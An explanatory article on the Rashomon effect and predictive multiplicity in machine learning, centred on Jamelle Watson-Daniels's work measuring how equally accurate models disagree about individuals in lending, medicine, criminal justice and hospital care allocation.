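# Jamelle Watson-Daniels on the Rashomon effect: fairness, accountability and AI policy

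## What is the Rashomon effect, and who is Jamelle Watson-Daniels?

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect, also called model multiplicity, occurs when many models perform about equally well on the same prediction task. These models can still give different predictions for the same person, so whether a bank lends to an applicant might depend on which model it uses. Jamelle Watson-Daniels, an applied mathematician who earned her doctorate at Harvard in 2024 and then joined Meta, has measured how often such predictions differ and argued that developers should report it.

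### Why many models tie

A prediction model, in this setting, is a rule that turns facts about a person (income, past arrests, number of prescriptions) into a guess about something nobody knows yet, such as whether that person will repay a loan. To make one, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes and picks a family of candidate rules, for instance all weighted sums of the facts with a cut-off. A computer then searches the family for the rule with the lowest average error on those cases. For yes-or-no predictions the average error is the share of cases the rule gets wrong:

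R̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here h is the rule, n the number of past cases, xᵢ the facts about person i and yᵢ the outcome for that person. The bracket equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

An average doesn't show who bears the errors. Two rules that each get 200 people in 1,000 wrong have the same R̂, whether they fail the same 200 people or two separate groups. Which rule a developer ends up with depends on factors other than R̂. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe every decision in building a model as a fork, including which facts to feed in, which past cases to include, which family of rules to search, and even which random numbers the search starts from.

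The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named the effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a violent incident report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened. In statistics, the effect is that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation using five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting equations generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and no variable appears in all three. He also found the effect in decision trees, where removing a random 2–3% of the data could give him a quite different tree with almost the same error. When he trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions of about equal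 quality.

Breiman was worried about explanation. If three equations fit the data equally well but each implies that different variables matter, an analyst is not justified in presenting one of them as the way nature works. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts this among Breiman's key arguments against the statistical tradition that tries to recover the process behind the data.

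The pattern is easy to reproduce on modern data. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used seven standard methods to predict who would default, based on credit records released by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Accuracy on unseen cases ranged only from about 70% to 74%, but the methods relied on different variables. Scrambling one variable, which measured how much revolving credit a person had used, raised the error measure of a logistic regression by 23% but did not affect the most accurate model.

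They also offer a theory of why this is so common, based on noise, meaning chance in the outcomes themselves. When chance plays a large part, a rule's score on past cases is a poor guide to its score on new ones, and elaborate rules fit accidents in the data. The developer notices this and switches to a simpler family of rules, where a larger fraction perform almost as well as the best one. On this theory, there can be very few good models for a complicated outcome that involves no chance, while there tend to be a great many for bail, lending and hospital readmission, where nobody can predict the outcome reliably. Predictions in these areas can also lead to someone being jailed or denied a loan.

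### Counting the people affected

Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Black and colleagues cite a pair of credit-scoring models that make identical predictions for everyone, one based on gender and the other on income and tax payments. It matters more to an applicant when the models' predictions differ. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) named this predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* and provided the definitions that Watson-Daniels later built on.

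They begin with a baseline model h₀, the one with the lowest error in a family H. They then choose an error tolerance ε, which fixes how much worse than the baseline a model may be and still count as equally good. Everything inside the tolerance forms a set:

S = {h in H : R̂(h) ≤ R̂(h₀) + ε}

Marx and colleagues call this the ε-level set, and most later writers call it the Rashomon set. With an 80% accurate baseline and a tolerance of one percentage point, it holds every model in the family that is at least 79% accurate. The tolerance is usually above zero because a model that does slightly worse on past cases may turn out to be better in use. The set depends on which family and tolerance people choose. Raising the tolerance can only add models, but widening the family can also remove some, because a wider family may contain a more accurate baseline, which raises the cut-off.

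Two measures follow for yes-or-no predictions. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction is changed from the baseline's by at least one model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set. In symbols the two differ only in where the maximum stands:

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

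Discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

For example, three models score ten people, each is 80% accurate, and together they make up the whole Rashomon set.

| Model | Wrong about persons | Disagrees with the baseline about persons |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 and 2 | – |
| Model B | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Model C | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 |

When there are only two possible answers, two models disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The baseline and model B are both wrong about person 2, so they agree there, but they disagree about persons 1 and 3. Persons 1 to 4 would each get a different answer from at least one of the two alternative models than from the baseline, so ambiguity is 40%. No single replacement changes more than two predictions, so discrepancy is 20%. Persons 5 to 10 get the same answer whichever model the developer picks.

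Marx and colleagues use ambiguity to identify the people whose answer depends on the developer's choice of model, and who they think should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. They use discrepancy to measure the most that swapping one model for another could change, since an organisation deploys one model at a time.

They also prove that discrepancy can never exceed twice the baseline's error plus ε. When two models disagree on a case, one of them is wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. In the ten-person case the ceiling is 40%, which the models would reach only if they shared no errors. Ambiguity has no such limit. Marx and colleagues construct a set of 100 cases, 25 at each corner of a square, with diagonally opposite corners sharing an outcome. No straight line can separate the two outcomes. Four different lines tie for the best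 result, each getting one corner wrong, and any two of them conflict on 50 cases. Discrepancy is therefore 50%, but ambiguity is 100% because all 100 predictions depend on which line the developer chooses.

For real data they used records that the news organisation ProPublica published on COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict reoffending. For each person in the data, their software looked for the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction, then checked whether its error fell within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, model choice affected the predictions of 44% of people, and one competing model alone conflicted with the baseline on over 17%. A person counts towards the 44% if even one model in the set would reverse their prediction, so the figure doesn't show how evenly the good models split on each person.

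More accurate models may not disagree less. Higher accuracy does lower the ceiling on disagreement, since two models at 92% accuracy can disagree about at most 16% of people, while two at 75% can disagree about as many as half. But Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity may increase with accuracy. They compare a straight-line model that is about 75% accurate with a more flexible one at 92%. The flexible model has a winding boundary between yes and no, and small changes in training can shift it in many more places. A straight line that barely moves from one training run to the next will produce much less disagreement than its ceiling allows.

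### Two readings of the effect

Black and colleagues regard multiplicity as both an opportunity and a problem. When many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose one that treats groups more equally, or one that gives rejected applicants a realistic way to qualify next time, without losing accuracy. But it is also harder to justify a rejection to an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. They call this a "crisis in justifiability".

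They object to choices nobody considered. They distinguish a random selection, which someone has deliberately left to chance, from an arbitrary one, made without thought and perhaps without anyone noticing that there was a choice. They argue that picking whichever model is slightly more accurate is often arbitrary in this sense. However, Black and colleagues report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a problem only when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, so that a person it rejects is shut out everywhere. Other legal scholars want protection against arbitrary automated decisions even where no single algorithm dominates.

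Rudin and colleagues are far more optimistic, writing that the effect brings "both magic and consternation, but mostly magic". One benefit is simplicity. If the good models fill a large region of the space of possible models, and every complicated model has a simple one close by, then some of the good models must be simple. On the FICO data, they found a decision tree with only seven end points that was about 72% accurate, comparable to boosted trees and a neural network. Another benefit is that users have more choice. Newer algorithms can list every good model of certain simple kinds, so a loan officer or doctor can search for one that fits what they know, such as one in which predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. *From Underspecification to Alignment*, a tutorial at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), similarly recommends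 choosing the high-performing model that best matches what users or society prefer.

The two camps agree on most of the facts. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that good models can conflict over individuals, and they cite Watson-Daniels among the people who have measured it. They disagree about how much the freedom to choose among those models resolves. Choosing the simplest or fairest of the tied models gives the developer a reason to offer the rejected applicant, which accuracy alone does not. But a preference for simplicity may still leave many models to choose from. One interactive display that Rudin and colleagues reproduce contains the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data. The benefits are also best established for tabular data with noisy outcomes, which covers lending and bail but not image recognition.

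### Watson-Daniels and the roads not taken

Berk Ustun, one of the three researchers who wrote the 2020 definitions, supervised Watson-Daniels's Harvard doctorate jointly with the computer scientist David Parkes. Her thesis, *The Roads Not Taken* (2024), takes its title from a comparison between a developer choosing a model and a traveller choosing a route. If one road is clearly the fastest, the choice is easy. If two take equally long, other things start to matter, such as whether there is a petrol station on the way or how likely the traffic is to build up. The equally fast roads represent models that perform equally well. An outsider who can see which other models were available is better placed to judge how much the developer's choice mattered.

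Watson-Daniels uses the image to make an argument about accountability. Computer scientists had earlier studied what they call recourse, meaning what a rejected person could change about themselves to get a different answer. She asks instead whether the developers could have changed that person's answer by making a different decision. If so, she argues, a lender's refusal may be arbitrary and hard to justify, and a doctor has reason to re-examine the patient. Her position is closer to that of Black and colleagues than to that of the enthusiasts, though she also wants to use multiplicity.

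Three co-authored papers supply most of the thesis. The first extends ambiguity and discrepancy from yes-or-no answers to estimates of risk. The second, *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens when developers could reasonably choose among several outcomes to predict. It came out of an internship at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2022. Solon Barocas also co-wrote the paper on the crisis in justifiability. The third paper in the thesis compares conflict among good models with the changes in individual predictions when a developer updates a model on new data.

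Watson-Daniels was an intern at Google in 2023. In April 2026, her website listed her as a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University lists the same position. Since her thesis, she has published on a wider range of topics, including how similar the outputs of language models are. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, written with Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), is about ranking online comments so that legitimate viewpoints stay visible. She also co-wrote, with many others, a safety report on Muse Spark, a Meta model.

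Earlier she was Director of Research at Data for Black Lives, a movement of activists, organisers and mathematicians. Her technical papers are much more restrained than the movement's profile of her, which contains the most openly political statement associated with her: that power over algorithms must move "from the hands of a few tech giants" to people fighting for liberation.

She has also taught the subject. At the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026, Prakhar Ganesh and Watson-Daniels presented *The Many Faces of Multiplicity in ML*, a tutorial prepared with six collaborators. It opens with an exercise in which each participant acts as a company, trains a hiring model and uses it to make decisions. Ganesh and other colleagues gave a shorter version in 2025, and its title slide does not list her.

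Watson-Daniels's public record on the Rashomon effect consists of papers, a thesis, conference talks and tutorial slides. She spoke at the Black in AI workshop in 2022, and stressed the need to report multiplicity in her abstract for the talk, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*. The conference-video site Underline lists her presentation of the same research at AAAI in 2023. She has given no known interview about her policy views at length, so those views have to come from the openings and closing discussions of technical work, most of it written with others.

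## How far do equally accurate models disagree about the same person?

Marx and colleagues' measures count people whose yes-or-no answer changes from one good model to another. Lenders, doctors and judges often use a risk percentage instead, which can change a lot without changing the yes-or-no answer. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun extended these measures to risk estimates in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, published at the AAAI conference in 2023.

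They illustrate the problem with 400 artificial cases, half of which have the outcome being predicted. Two models make the same yes-or-no predictions and score almost the same on three standard tests of performance. But the first model gives one case a risk of 9.3%, while the second gives it 40.0%. Both figures are below 50%, so both models predict no, and the older measures don't count this as a conflict. A clinic that treats everyone with a risk above 20% would treat such a patient only if it used the second model.

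### Measuring conflict in risk

The 2023 experiments use logistic regression, which adds up a person's facts xᵢ using weights w and turns the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

g(xᵢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·xᵢ))

Training picks the weights with the lowest log-loss, which is the average penalty for a model's estimates across everyone in the data. The penalty rises steeply when a confident estimate turns out wrong. For someone who defaulted on a loan, it is about 0.11 if the model estimated a 90% chance of default and about 2.30 if it estimated 10%. The baseline g₀ has the lowest log-loss, and the Rashomon set S contains every logistic regression whose log-loss is at most ε higher. An ε of 1% means 0.01 of log-loss, not one percentage point of accuracy. On the breast cancer data the baseline's log-loss is 0.471, so at that ε, models with a log-loss of up to 0.481 count as equally good.

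The viable prediction range is the lowest and highest risk that models in the set give one person:

V(xᵢ) = [min over g in S of g(xᵢ), max over g in S of g(xᵢ)]

Suppose the baseline puts a borrower's risk of default at 15% and the range runs from 8% to 40%. The lender then knows that some equally good model would put the risk 25 points higher. To count the people in this position, someone has to decide how large a change matters. This is the deviation threshold δ, and an estimate conflicts with the baseline's if it differs by at least δ:

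Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[max over g in S of |g(xᵢ) − g₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ]

Discrepancy = max over g in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[|g(xᵢ) − g₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ]

The right δ depends on the decision. In her thesis, Watson-Daniels describes a court that sorts defendants into four risk bands, with boundaries at 10%, 20% and 30%. A rise of 10 points moves anyone in the lower three bands up at least one band. She also describes a guideline for doctors to prescribe a blood thinner once a patient's stroke risk reaches about 2.9%, and not to prescribe one below 0.3%. Under that guideline, a difference of one point can change the treatment, so a δ of 20 points would miss nearly every change that mattered.

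### Retraining the model for one person at a time

The Rashomon set contains infinitely many logistic regressions, so nobody can check them all. To compute ambiguity, the researchers go through a list of target risks for each person: 1%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% and 99%. For each target, they retrain the model to get the lowest log-loss it can while meeting one constraint. The person's predicted risk must be at least the target if the target is above their baseline risk, or at most the target if it is below. If the retrained model's log-loss is within ε of the baseline model's, it belongs to the Rashomon set. For the 961 people in the breast cancer data, this takes up to about 10,000 rounds of training.

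For the borrower at 15%, the best model that gives a risk of at least 40% might have a log-loss 0.008 above the baseline's. That is within the tolerance at ε = 1%, so the borrower counts as ambiguous at a threshold of 20 points. If the log-loss were 0.015 above, no logistic regression within the tolerance could raise the risk to 40%, because the computer has already found the best one that does. A model that gives 35% might still qualify, but the method can miss that conflict because 35% isn't on the list. Any conflict it finds is real. The method is exact if the list includes the points δ above and δ below each person's baseline risk.

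Discrepancy needs a different search because a single model has to change many people's estimates at once. The researchers give each person an on-off variable, which is on when that person's estimated risk has moved by at least δ. An optimisation program then searches for the weights that turn on the most variables while keeping log-loss within the tolerance. Log-loss is a curved function of the weights, which makes the problem hard to solve directly, so the program starts with a rough approximation made of straight lines. Each time it finds a promising set of weights, it computes the true log-loss and, if that is too high, adds another line to improve the approximation. It continues until it finds the true maximum number of people whose estimates can change this much.

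### Many people, but few at a time

The researchers applied both methods to seven public datasets. The table gives the results for three of them at a threshold of 20 percentage points.

| Prediction task | Measure | ε = 0.5% | ε = 1% | ε = 2% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (961 people) | Ambiguity | 10.5% | 35.3% | 77.1% | 100% |
| | Discrepancy | 1.7% | 3.6% | 12.6% | 36.3% |
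| Sleep apnea (1,537 people) | Ambiguity | 78.4% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| | Discrepancy | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 20.9% |
| Rearrest (5,380 people) | Ambiguity | 16.3% | 51.4% | 100% | 100% |
| | Discrepancy | 2.5% | 5.4% | 11.4% | 25.9% |

At ε = 1%, 95.8% of sleep apnea patients could get a predicted risk at least 20 points away from the baseline model's. No single replacement model moves more than 1.2% of patients (about 18 people) that far, so it would take at least about 80 models to reach all of the 95.8%. For breast cancer and rearrest, it would take about ten.

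The two measures diverge because log-loss is an average. If the predicted risk for a patient without sleep apnea rises from 10% to 30%, that patient's own loss rises by about 0.25, but this adds only 0.00016 to the average over 1,537 patients, about one-sixtieth of the tolerance. Most of the increase in average loss comes from other patients, whose predictions also shift because the model uses the same weights for everyone. A model can often change one person's prediction a lot and stay within the tolerance, but changing hundreds of predictions that much at once uses it up.

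For a sleep apnea patient counted in the ambiguity figure, the data and the required level of performance don't settle their risk to within 20 points. Most good models might still give that patient similar estimates, because one model that differs by 20 points is enough for the patient to be counted. The discrepancy figure means that if the hospital switched to any other logistic regression in the set, the risk estimates of at most about 18 of these patients would change by at least 20 points. This limit doesn't apply to switching to a neural network, which is outside the family of models that the researchers searched. Both figures describe the people in the training data and might differ for new patients.

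Watson-Daniels and her co-authors also interpret ambiguity in practical terms, as the share of patients for whom doctors would have no estimate if they refused to use any that conflicts with another good model's. On the sleep apnea data, doctors following this rule would have to abandon the model.

These results depend heavily on the tolerance, ε. Ambiguity in the rearrest data rises from 16.3% to 100% as ε goes from 0.5% to 2%, so the 51.4% figure for rearrest applies to only one value of ε. The researchers recommend setting ε according to how uncertain the baseline's own performance is, for instance by resampling the data and seeing how much the score varies. However, their main results use the same four round values of ε for every dataset, so a reader can't tell which column of the table fits which task.

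Ambiguity also depends on the choice of performance measure. A common alternative to log-loss is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. One dataset in Watson-Daniels's thesis records whether people opened a bank account after a marketing call. On that dataset, ambiguity is 97% among models within 0.01 of the best log-loss, but 31% among models within half a point of the baseline's AUC and 62% within a full point. The two scales aren't comparable, so none of these figures is the correct one. The AUC figures are minimums, because the retraining step optimizes for log-loss and may miss models with a good AUC. Watson-Daniels concludes that developers should measure multiplicity with whatever metric they use to judge their models.

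### Who is affected

The researchers generated artificial data and varied one feature at a time to find out what makes a person's estimate unstable, with ε at 5% and δ at 20 points. When they made the two outcomes overlap more, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21%. This fits the theory of Rudin and colleagues that noisy outcomes allow more good models. Unusual cases were more often ambiguous near the boundary between yes and no than far from it.

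In another experiment, a majority and a minority followed different statistical patterns, so a model that suited one group did worse on the other. With ten majority cases for every minority case, overall ambiguity was only 7%, but it was much higher in the minority than in the majority. A small group adds little to the average log-loss, so its estimates can probably change without raising that average much. A low overall figure can therefore hide very unstable estimates for a small group. When the groups were the same size, overall ambiguity rose to 53%.

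The real data show similar patterns. In the breast cancer data at ε = 1%, 92% of patients whose recorded facts matched nobody else's were ambiguous, compared with 8% of those with more than 20 exact matches. The gap was narrower in census data on who earned over $50,000, at 82% and 50%. Estimates near 50% were also especially unstable. Every breast cancer patient with a baseline risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous, compared with 6% of those below 10%.

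Part of that last difference comes from the researchers' definition of a conflict as a change of at least 20 percentage points in predicted risk. Logistic regression works on odds, so a 20-point rise is much harder to reach from a low starting risk. Going from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 2.3, while going from 5% to 25% multiplies them by 6.3. Under this definition, a patient whose risk could be either 2% or 12% counts as stable, although a sixfold difference might well change the treatment.

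For rearrest predictions, Watson-Daniels and her co-authors also report ambiguity by group. At ε = 1% and δ = 20 points, it was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. They take this as evidence that multiplicity can disproportionately affect historically marginalised groups, and argue for reporting it by group. The Hispanic figure supports them, but African Americans had the lowest of the three, so marginalisation alone doesn't predict who is affected. The experiment on artificial minorities suggests that a group's size and how far its pattern differs from the majority's may matter more. That explanation is hard to check because the researchers don't report how many people each percentage is based on. They also state that they don't endorse the current use of such prediction tools in criminal justice.

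### When a developer updates the model

Ambiguity concerns models that a developer could have built. Predictions about people also change when the developer replaces a model, and researchers call the share of predictions that change predictive churn. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can range from 1%, if the new model only corrects old mistakes, to 19%, if the two models share no mistakes.

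In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) asked whether the people affected by model updates are the same people on whom good models already disagree. They trained neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data. They simulated a large update by training an old model on half of the data and a new one on all of it, and a small update by training the old model on 95% instead. They also retrained the old model from different random starting points, kept the versions that performed well enough, and flagged every person in a separate test sample for whom any two versions gave different yes-or-no predictions.

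This method samples models that ordinary training produces, without searching for the worst case. It flagged between 2.1% and 5.3% of people, far fewer than in the 2023 paper. The gap is probably partly because random retraining rarely produces the extreme models that a deliberate search finds. The two studies also use different kinds of model and different definitions of conflict, which may also contribute to the gap.

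The flagged people included 73% to 91% of those whose prediction changed after small updates, and 44% to 68% after large ones. The overlap was above half in ten of the twelve comparisons. On the census data, a standard network's flags covered 4.7% of people but caught 58% of those affected by the large update, compared with about 4.7% if people had been flagged at random. A lender relying on such flags would still have failed to warn the other 42%. In one of the mortgage results, the flagged group reportedly contained 68% of the 4.2% of people whose prediction changed, but that is more people than the 2.1% who were flagged. The overlaps and the rates may come from different runs.

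Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that predictions are slightly more sensitive to retraining than to new data. Their conclusion holds for small updates, but with standard networks, the large update changed more predictions than retraining did on two of the three datasets.

They also derive limits on churn. For a smoothed version of it, the expected churn between any good old model and any good new one is at most

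β√(πn)/γ + 2ε

Here β is the most that one person's score can move when a single training case changes, n is the number of training cases, and γ is the width of a band near the cut-off where a score counts as partly wrong. The limit is informative only for very stable training methods, because β has to shrink faster than 1/√n for the first term to fall as the data grow. Two models from the same random training process also have the same expected churn, so a developer who swaps one for the other without further analysis shouldn't expect a smoother update.

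They then tested whether a network designed to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions would be more stable. Its estimates take account of how far a new case lies from the training cases. This network was less stable, giving conflicting predictions for 10% to 14% of people. The researchers suggest that such networks may place predictions where a small change in training pushes them across the cut-off. The uncertainty estimates tended to be high for the people whose predictions changed, but they did not reliably identify the people on whom the standard networks conflicted. A developer therefore can't rely on one kind of network to find the unstable cases of another.

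### Language models

A language model's predictions can change without retraining if the user words or arranges the prompt differently. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) applied the ambiguity measure to a set of equivalent prompts instead of a set of good models. On multiple-choice medical questions, changing the prompt moved one model's accuracy by less than half a point from an average of 29%, but it changed the model's answer to 52% of the questions. The models in this comparison were old and weak, and guessing would produce much of the same pattern. But low accuracy isn't the whole explanation. On a test of common misconceptions, the same model was right only 20% of the time but changed its answer on just 23% of questions, usually giving the same wrong answer.

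Agreement between models can also be harmful, because every model may reject the same person. Researchers call this uniformity monoculture, and it seems to contradict the claim that equally good models vary too much. Gorecki and Hardt tested both claims in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The results fell between the two extremes. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the prompt produced some variety even within a single model.

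Whether two models agree too much depends on how much agreement the analyst expects. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they should agree on 68% of the questions. But if both always get the easiest 60% right and guess on the rest, they are still 80% accurate and should agree on 80%. Agreement of 80% would therefore look suspicious under the first assumption but normal under the second. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that estimates of monoculture can almost vanish when analysts change the level of agreement they expect, or which models and questions they include.

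Watson-Daniels's recent work on language models concerns variety within one model's answers. She is the last-named author of *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), which argues that whether variety is desirable depends on the request. The paper divides requests into eight types. For example, a question with one correct answer should get the same answer every time, a maths problem can have several methods but one result, and a request for a story should produce different plots.

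The researchers asked models for five responses to each request. Under general instructions to vary the answer, questions with one correct answer got about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. The researchers then had the model identify the type of request first and gave it instructions about which differences made sense. With these instructions, three commercial models gave one consistent answer to factual questions, and maths problems got two or three different methods. Creative requests also produced more variety than under the general instructions.

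The researchers tested their idea of a meaningful difference by having 22 people compare 105 pairs of responses. Language models that judged the pairs using the eight types closely matched the majority human view, with correlations of at least 0.90. The test left out maths because the participants lacked the background. The method works less well on the smaller open-weight models, which identified the type of request correctly only about half the time, compared with 85% for the commercial ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that more variety within each model may also make different models less alike, but their experiments don't measure that.

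## Can the choice of what to predict make the allocation of help fairer?

The competing models described so far all predict the same outcome. Developers also choose which outcome to predict (the target), and that choice can determine who gets help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients with complex needs. At one large hospital, a risk score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for a programme of extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

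The algorithm predicted healthcare costs rather than illness. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients. A model that predicts costs well will therefore tend to rank them lower. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *Research Insights*, a summary of the study by the health-policy foundation NIHCM, they reached that estimate by swapping patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. They tested alternative algorithms separately.

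In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels and colleagues treat the choice of target as a source of multiplicity. Earlier researchers had left it out because they considered a different target a different task. Watson-Daniels and colleagues reply that the hospital's real task is to allocate places, and that several targets might serve it. An employer hiring sales staff could predict annual sales, or how well an applicant will work with others. Even a lender that predicts default has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default.

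### A fixed number of places

When places are limited, a person's rank matters more than their score. If every patient's predicted risk rises by ten points, the same patients get places. But a patient whose own score hasn't changed can lose a place because someone else's has risen. The older yes-or-no measure of ambiguity doesn't suit this setting, because a model can change many answers just by predicting yes for more people, while a hospital with 40 places can't give them to more than 40 patients.

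Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore compare models that all fill the same number of places, κ. Person i is in the top group under model h if their rank τᵢ(h) is κ or better:

Top(i, h) = 1[τᵢ(h) ≤ κ]

Top-κ ambiguity is the share of people who move into or out of the top group when some other good model replaces the baseline:

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[Top(i, h) ≠ Top(i, h₀)]

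A second version counts only the people who could lose a place they have under the baseline, and divides by κ instead of n.

The researchers use linear regression, which scores each person with a weighted sum of their facts and minimises the total squared error. They first transform the facts so that they are uncorrelated and on one scale. The Rashomon set then consists of every model whose weights w satisfy

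‖w − w₀‖² ≤ ε

where w₀ stands for the baseline's weights. In other words, the good models fill a ball of radius √ε around the baseline. (One statement of this result in the paper omits the square, but the proof and the optimisation program include it.)

This makes it possible to rule some people out without searching through models. The gap between two people's scores is (xᵢ − xⱼ)·w. Replacing w₀ with w changes the gap by (xᵢ − xⱼ)·(w − w₀), and a product like this can't exceed the lengths of its two parts multiplied together. The gap can therefore shift by at most

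√ε × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Suppose √ε is 0.1 and the distance between two patients' features is 2. No good model can shift the gap between their predictions by more than 0.2. A patient who trails by 0.5 under the baseline will trail by at least 0.3 under every good model, but one who trails by 0.15 might overtake the other. The limit is tighter for patients with similar features. At a distance of 0.5, the gap can shift by only 0.05, so a patient who trails by 0.15 stays behind under every good model.

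A patient can never enter the top group if at least κ other people score higher than them under every good model. For everyone else outside the group, the researchers try the good model that gives the patient the highest score. If that model puts the patient in the group, no further search is needed. If it doesn't, another good model might still do so by lowering competitors' scores, so an optimisation program searches for the best rank the patient can reach. The first two tests are quick and usually leave few patients for this slow search.

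### Mixing several targets

Instead of choosing one target, a developer can predict several and combine the predictions in an index model:

ŷ(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_K ŷ_K(x)

Each ŷₖ is a prediction for one target. The weights α add up to 1 and can't be negative, so putting all the weight on one target is a special case. The developer must first put the predictions on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the results. Some public agencies already combine predictions this way. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people get housing services first, adds up the predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking and at least four emergency-room visits within a year. Watson-Daniels and colleagues cite it as an example without endorsing it.

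Suppose three patients compete for one place, with these scores:

| Patient | Predicted costs | Predicted illness | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Patient A gets the place if the hospital selects by costs, and patient B gets it if the hospital selects by illness. If the hospital combines the two and gives costs a weight between 40% and 60%, patient C gets it. A mix can therefore select someone whom neither target would select alone.

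The researchers found the same effect in partly artificial data, where they concentrated a protected group in middle age. In one version, the first target favoured younger patients and the second favoured older ones. Models that predicted either target alone did not give priority to the middle-aged, but a model that predicted a weighted mix of the two did. When one target already favoured the middle-aged, the best index model used only that target.

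### What happened on the hospital data

Watson-Daniels and colleagues then used an artificial dataset, modeled on the real records, that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained separate models to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic illnesses. A program searched for the weights on these three predictions that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. It found weights of 0.05 for total costs, 0 for avoidable costs and 0.95 for illness, and the researchers checked the result on patients they had held back.

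Changing who was selected had little effect on how well the models did on the three outcomes. For each outcome, the researchers measured the selected patients' share of the total, such as their share of all chronic illnesses. The models differed by less than five percentage points on this measure, but by more than ten points in the share of selected patients who were Black. The index model selected a group with a high share of Black patients and still did reasonably well on all three outcomes. The hospital could also keep the separate predictions for other purposes, such as budgeting.

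But this index model puts 95% of the weight on illness, so it is close to one that predicts illness alone. Obermeyer and colleagues had already found less racial bias with that target, so most of the gain over predicting costs probably comes from the switch to illness. Watson-Daniels and her co-authors show the comparison in a bar chart but don't quantify what mixing adds.

They judge fairness by the share of places that goes to each group. Watson-Daniels explains in her thesis that she doesn't use error rates because a model can select the same proportion of qualified people from two groups and still give the groups very unequal access. It's also unclear how to weigh errors on one target against errors on another when nobody knows which target is right. But a group's share doesn't show whether the sickest patients got places. Raising the Black share is a reasonable aim here because there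 is evidence that selecting patients by predicted cost misses sicker Black patients. Without such evidence, the same search could take places from people in greater need.

The researchers also measured ambiguity in a sample of 1,000 patients competing for 40 places. Among good models of a single target, it ranged from just above 1% for chronic illness to slightly above 2% for total costs. Across all mixes of the three targets, it was nearly 5%. A chart label in the thesis shows that these are shares of the 1,000 patients. The text refers to the version that divides by κ, the number of places, but that can't be right, because one patient out of 40 would be 2.5%, which is more than any of the single-target figures. So the choice among models of one target affected roughly 10 to 20 patients, and the choice of weights affected nearly 50. These percentages are far lower than the ambiguity in risk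 scores, but the choice of weights still affected more patients than there were places.

A single-target model counted as acceptable only if its squared error was within a set tolerance, at most about 2.5%, of the best model's, while an index model could use any set of weights, even one that put everything on total costs. Watson-Daniels and colleagues argue that if each target has merit on its own, any combination is arguably reasonable too. But it is hard to accept that total costs has merit on its own, given what Obermeyer and colleagues found. Dropping that target could lower the 5% figure but not raise it.

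### Does agreement between models justify a decision?

Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a patient a stable point if every acceptable model selects them or every acceptable model leaves them out. When the hospital selected the top 10%, more than half of the places went to the same patients whatever the weights. That share rises with the number of places, and it must reach 100% when there is a place for everyone.

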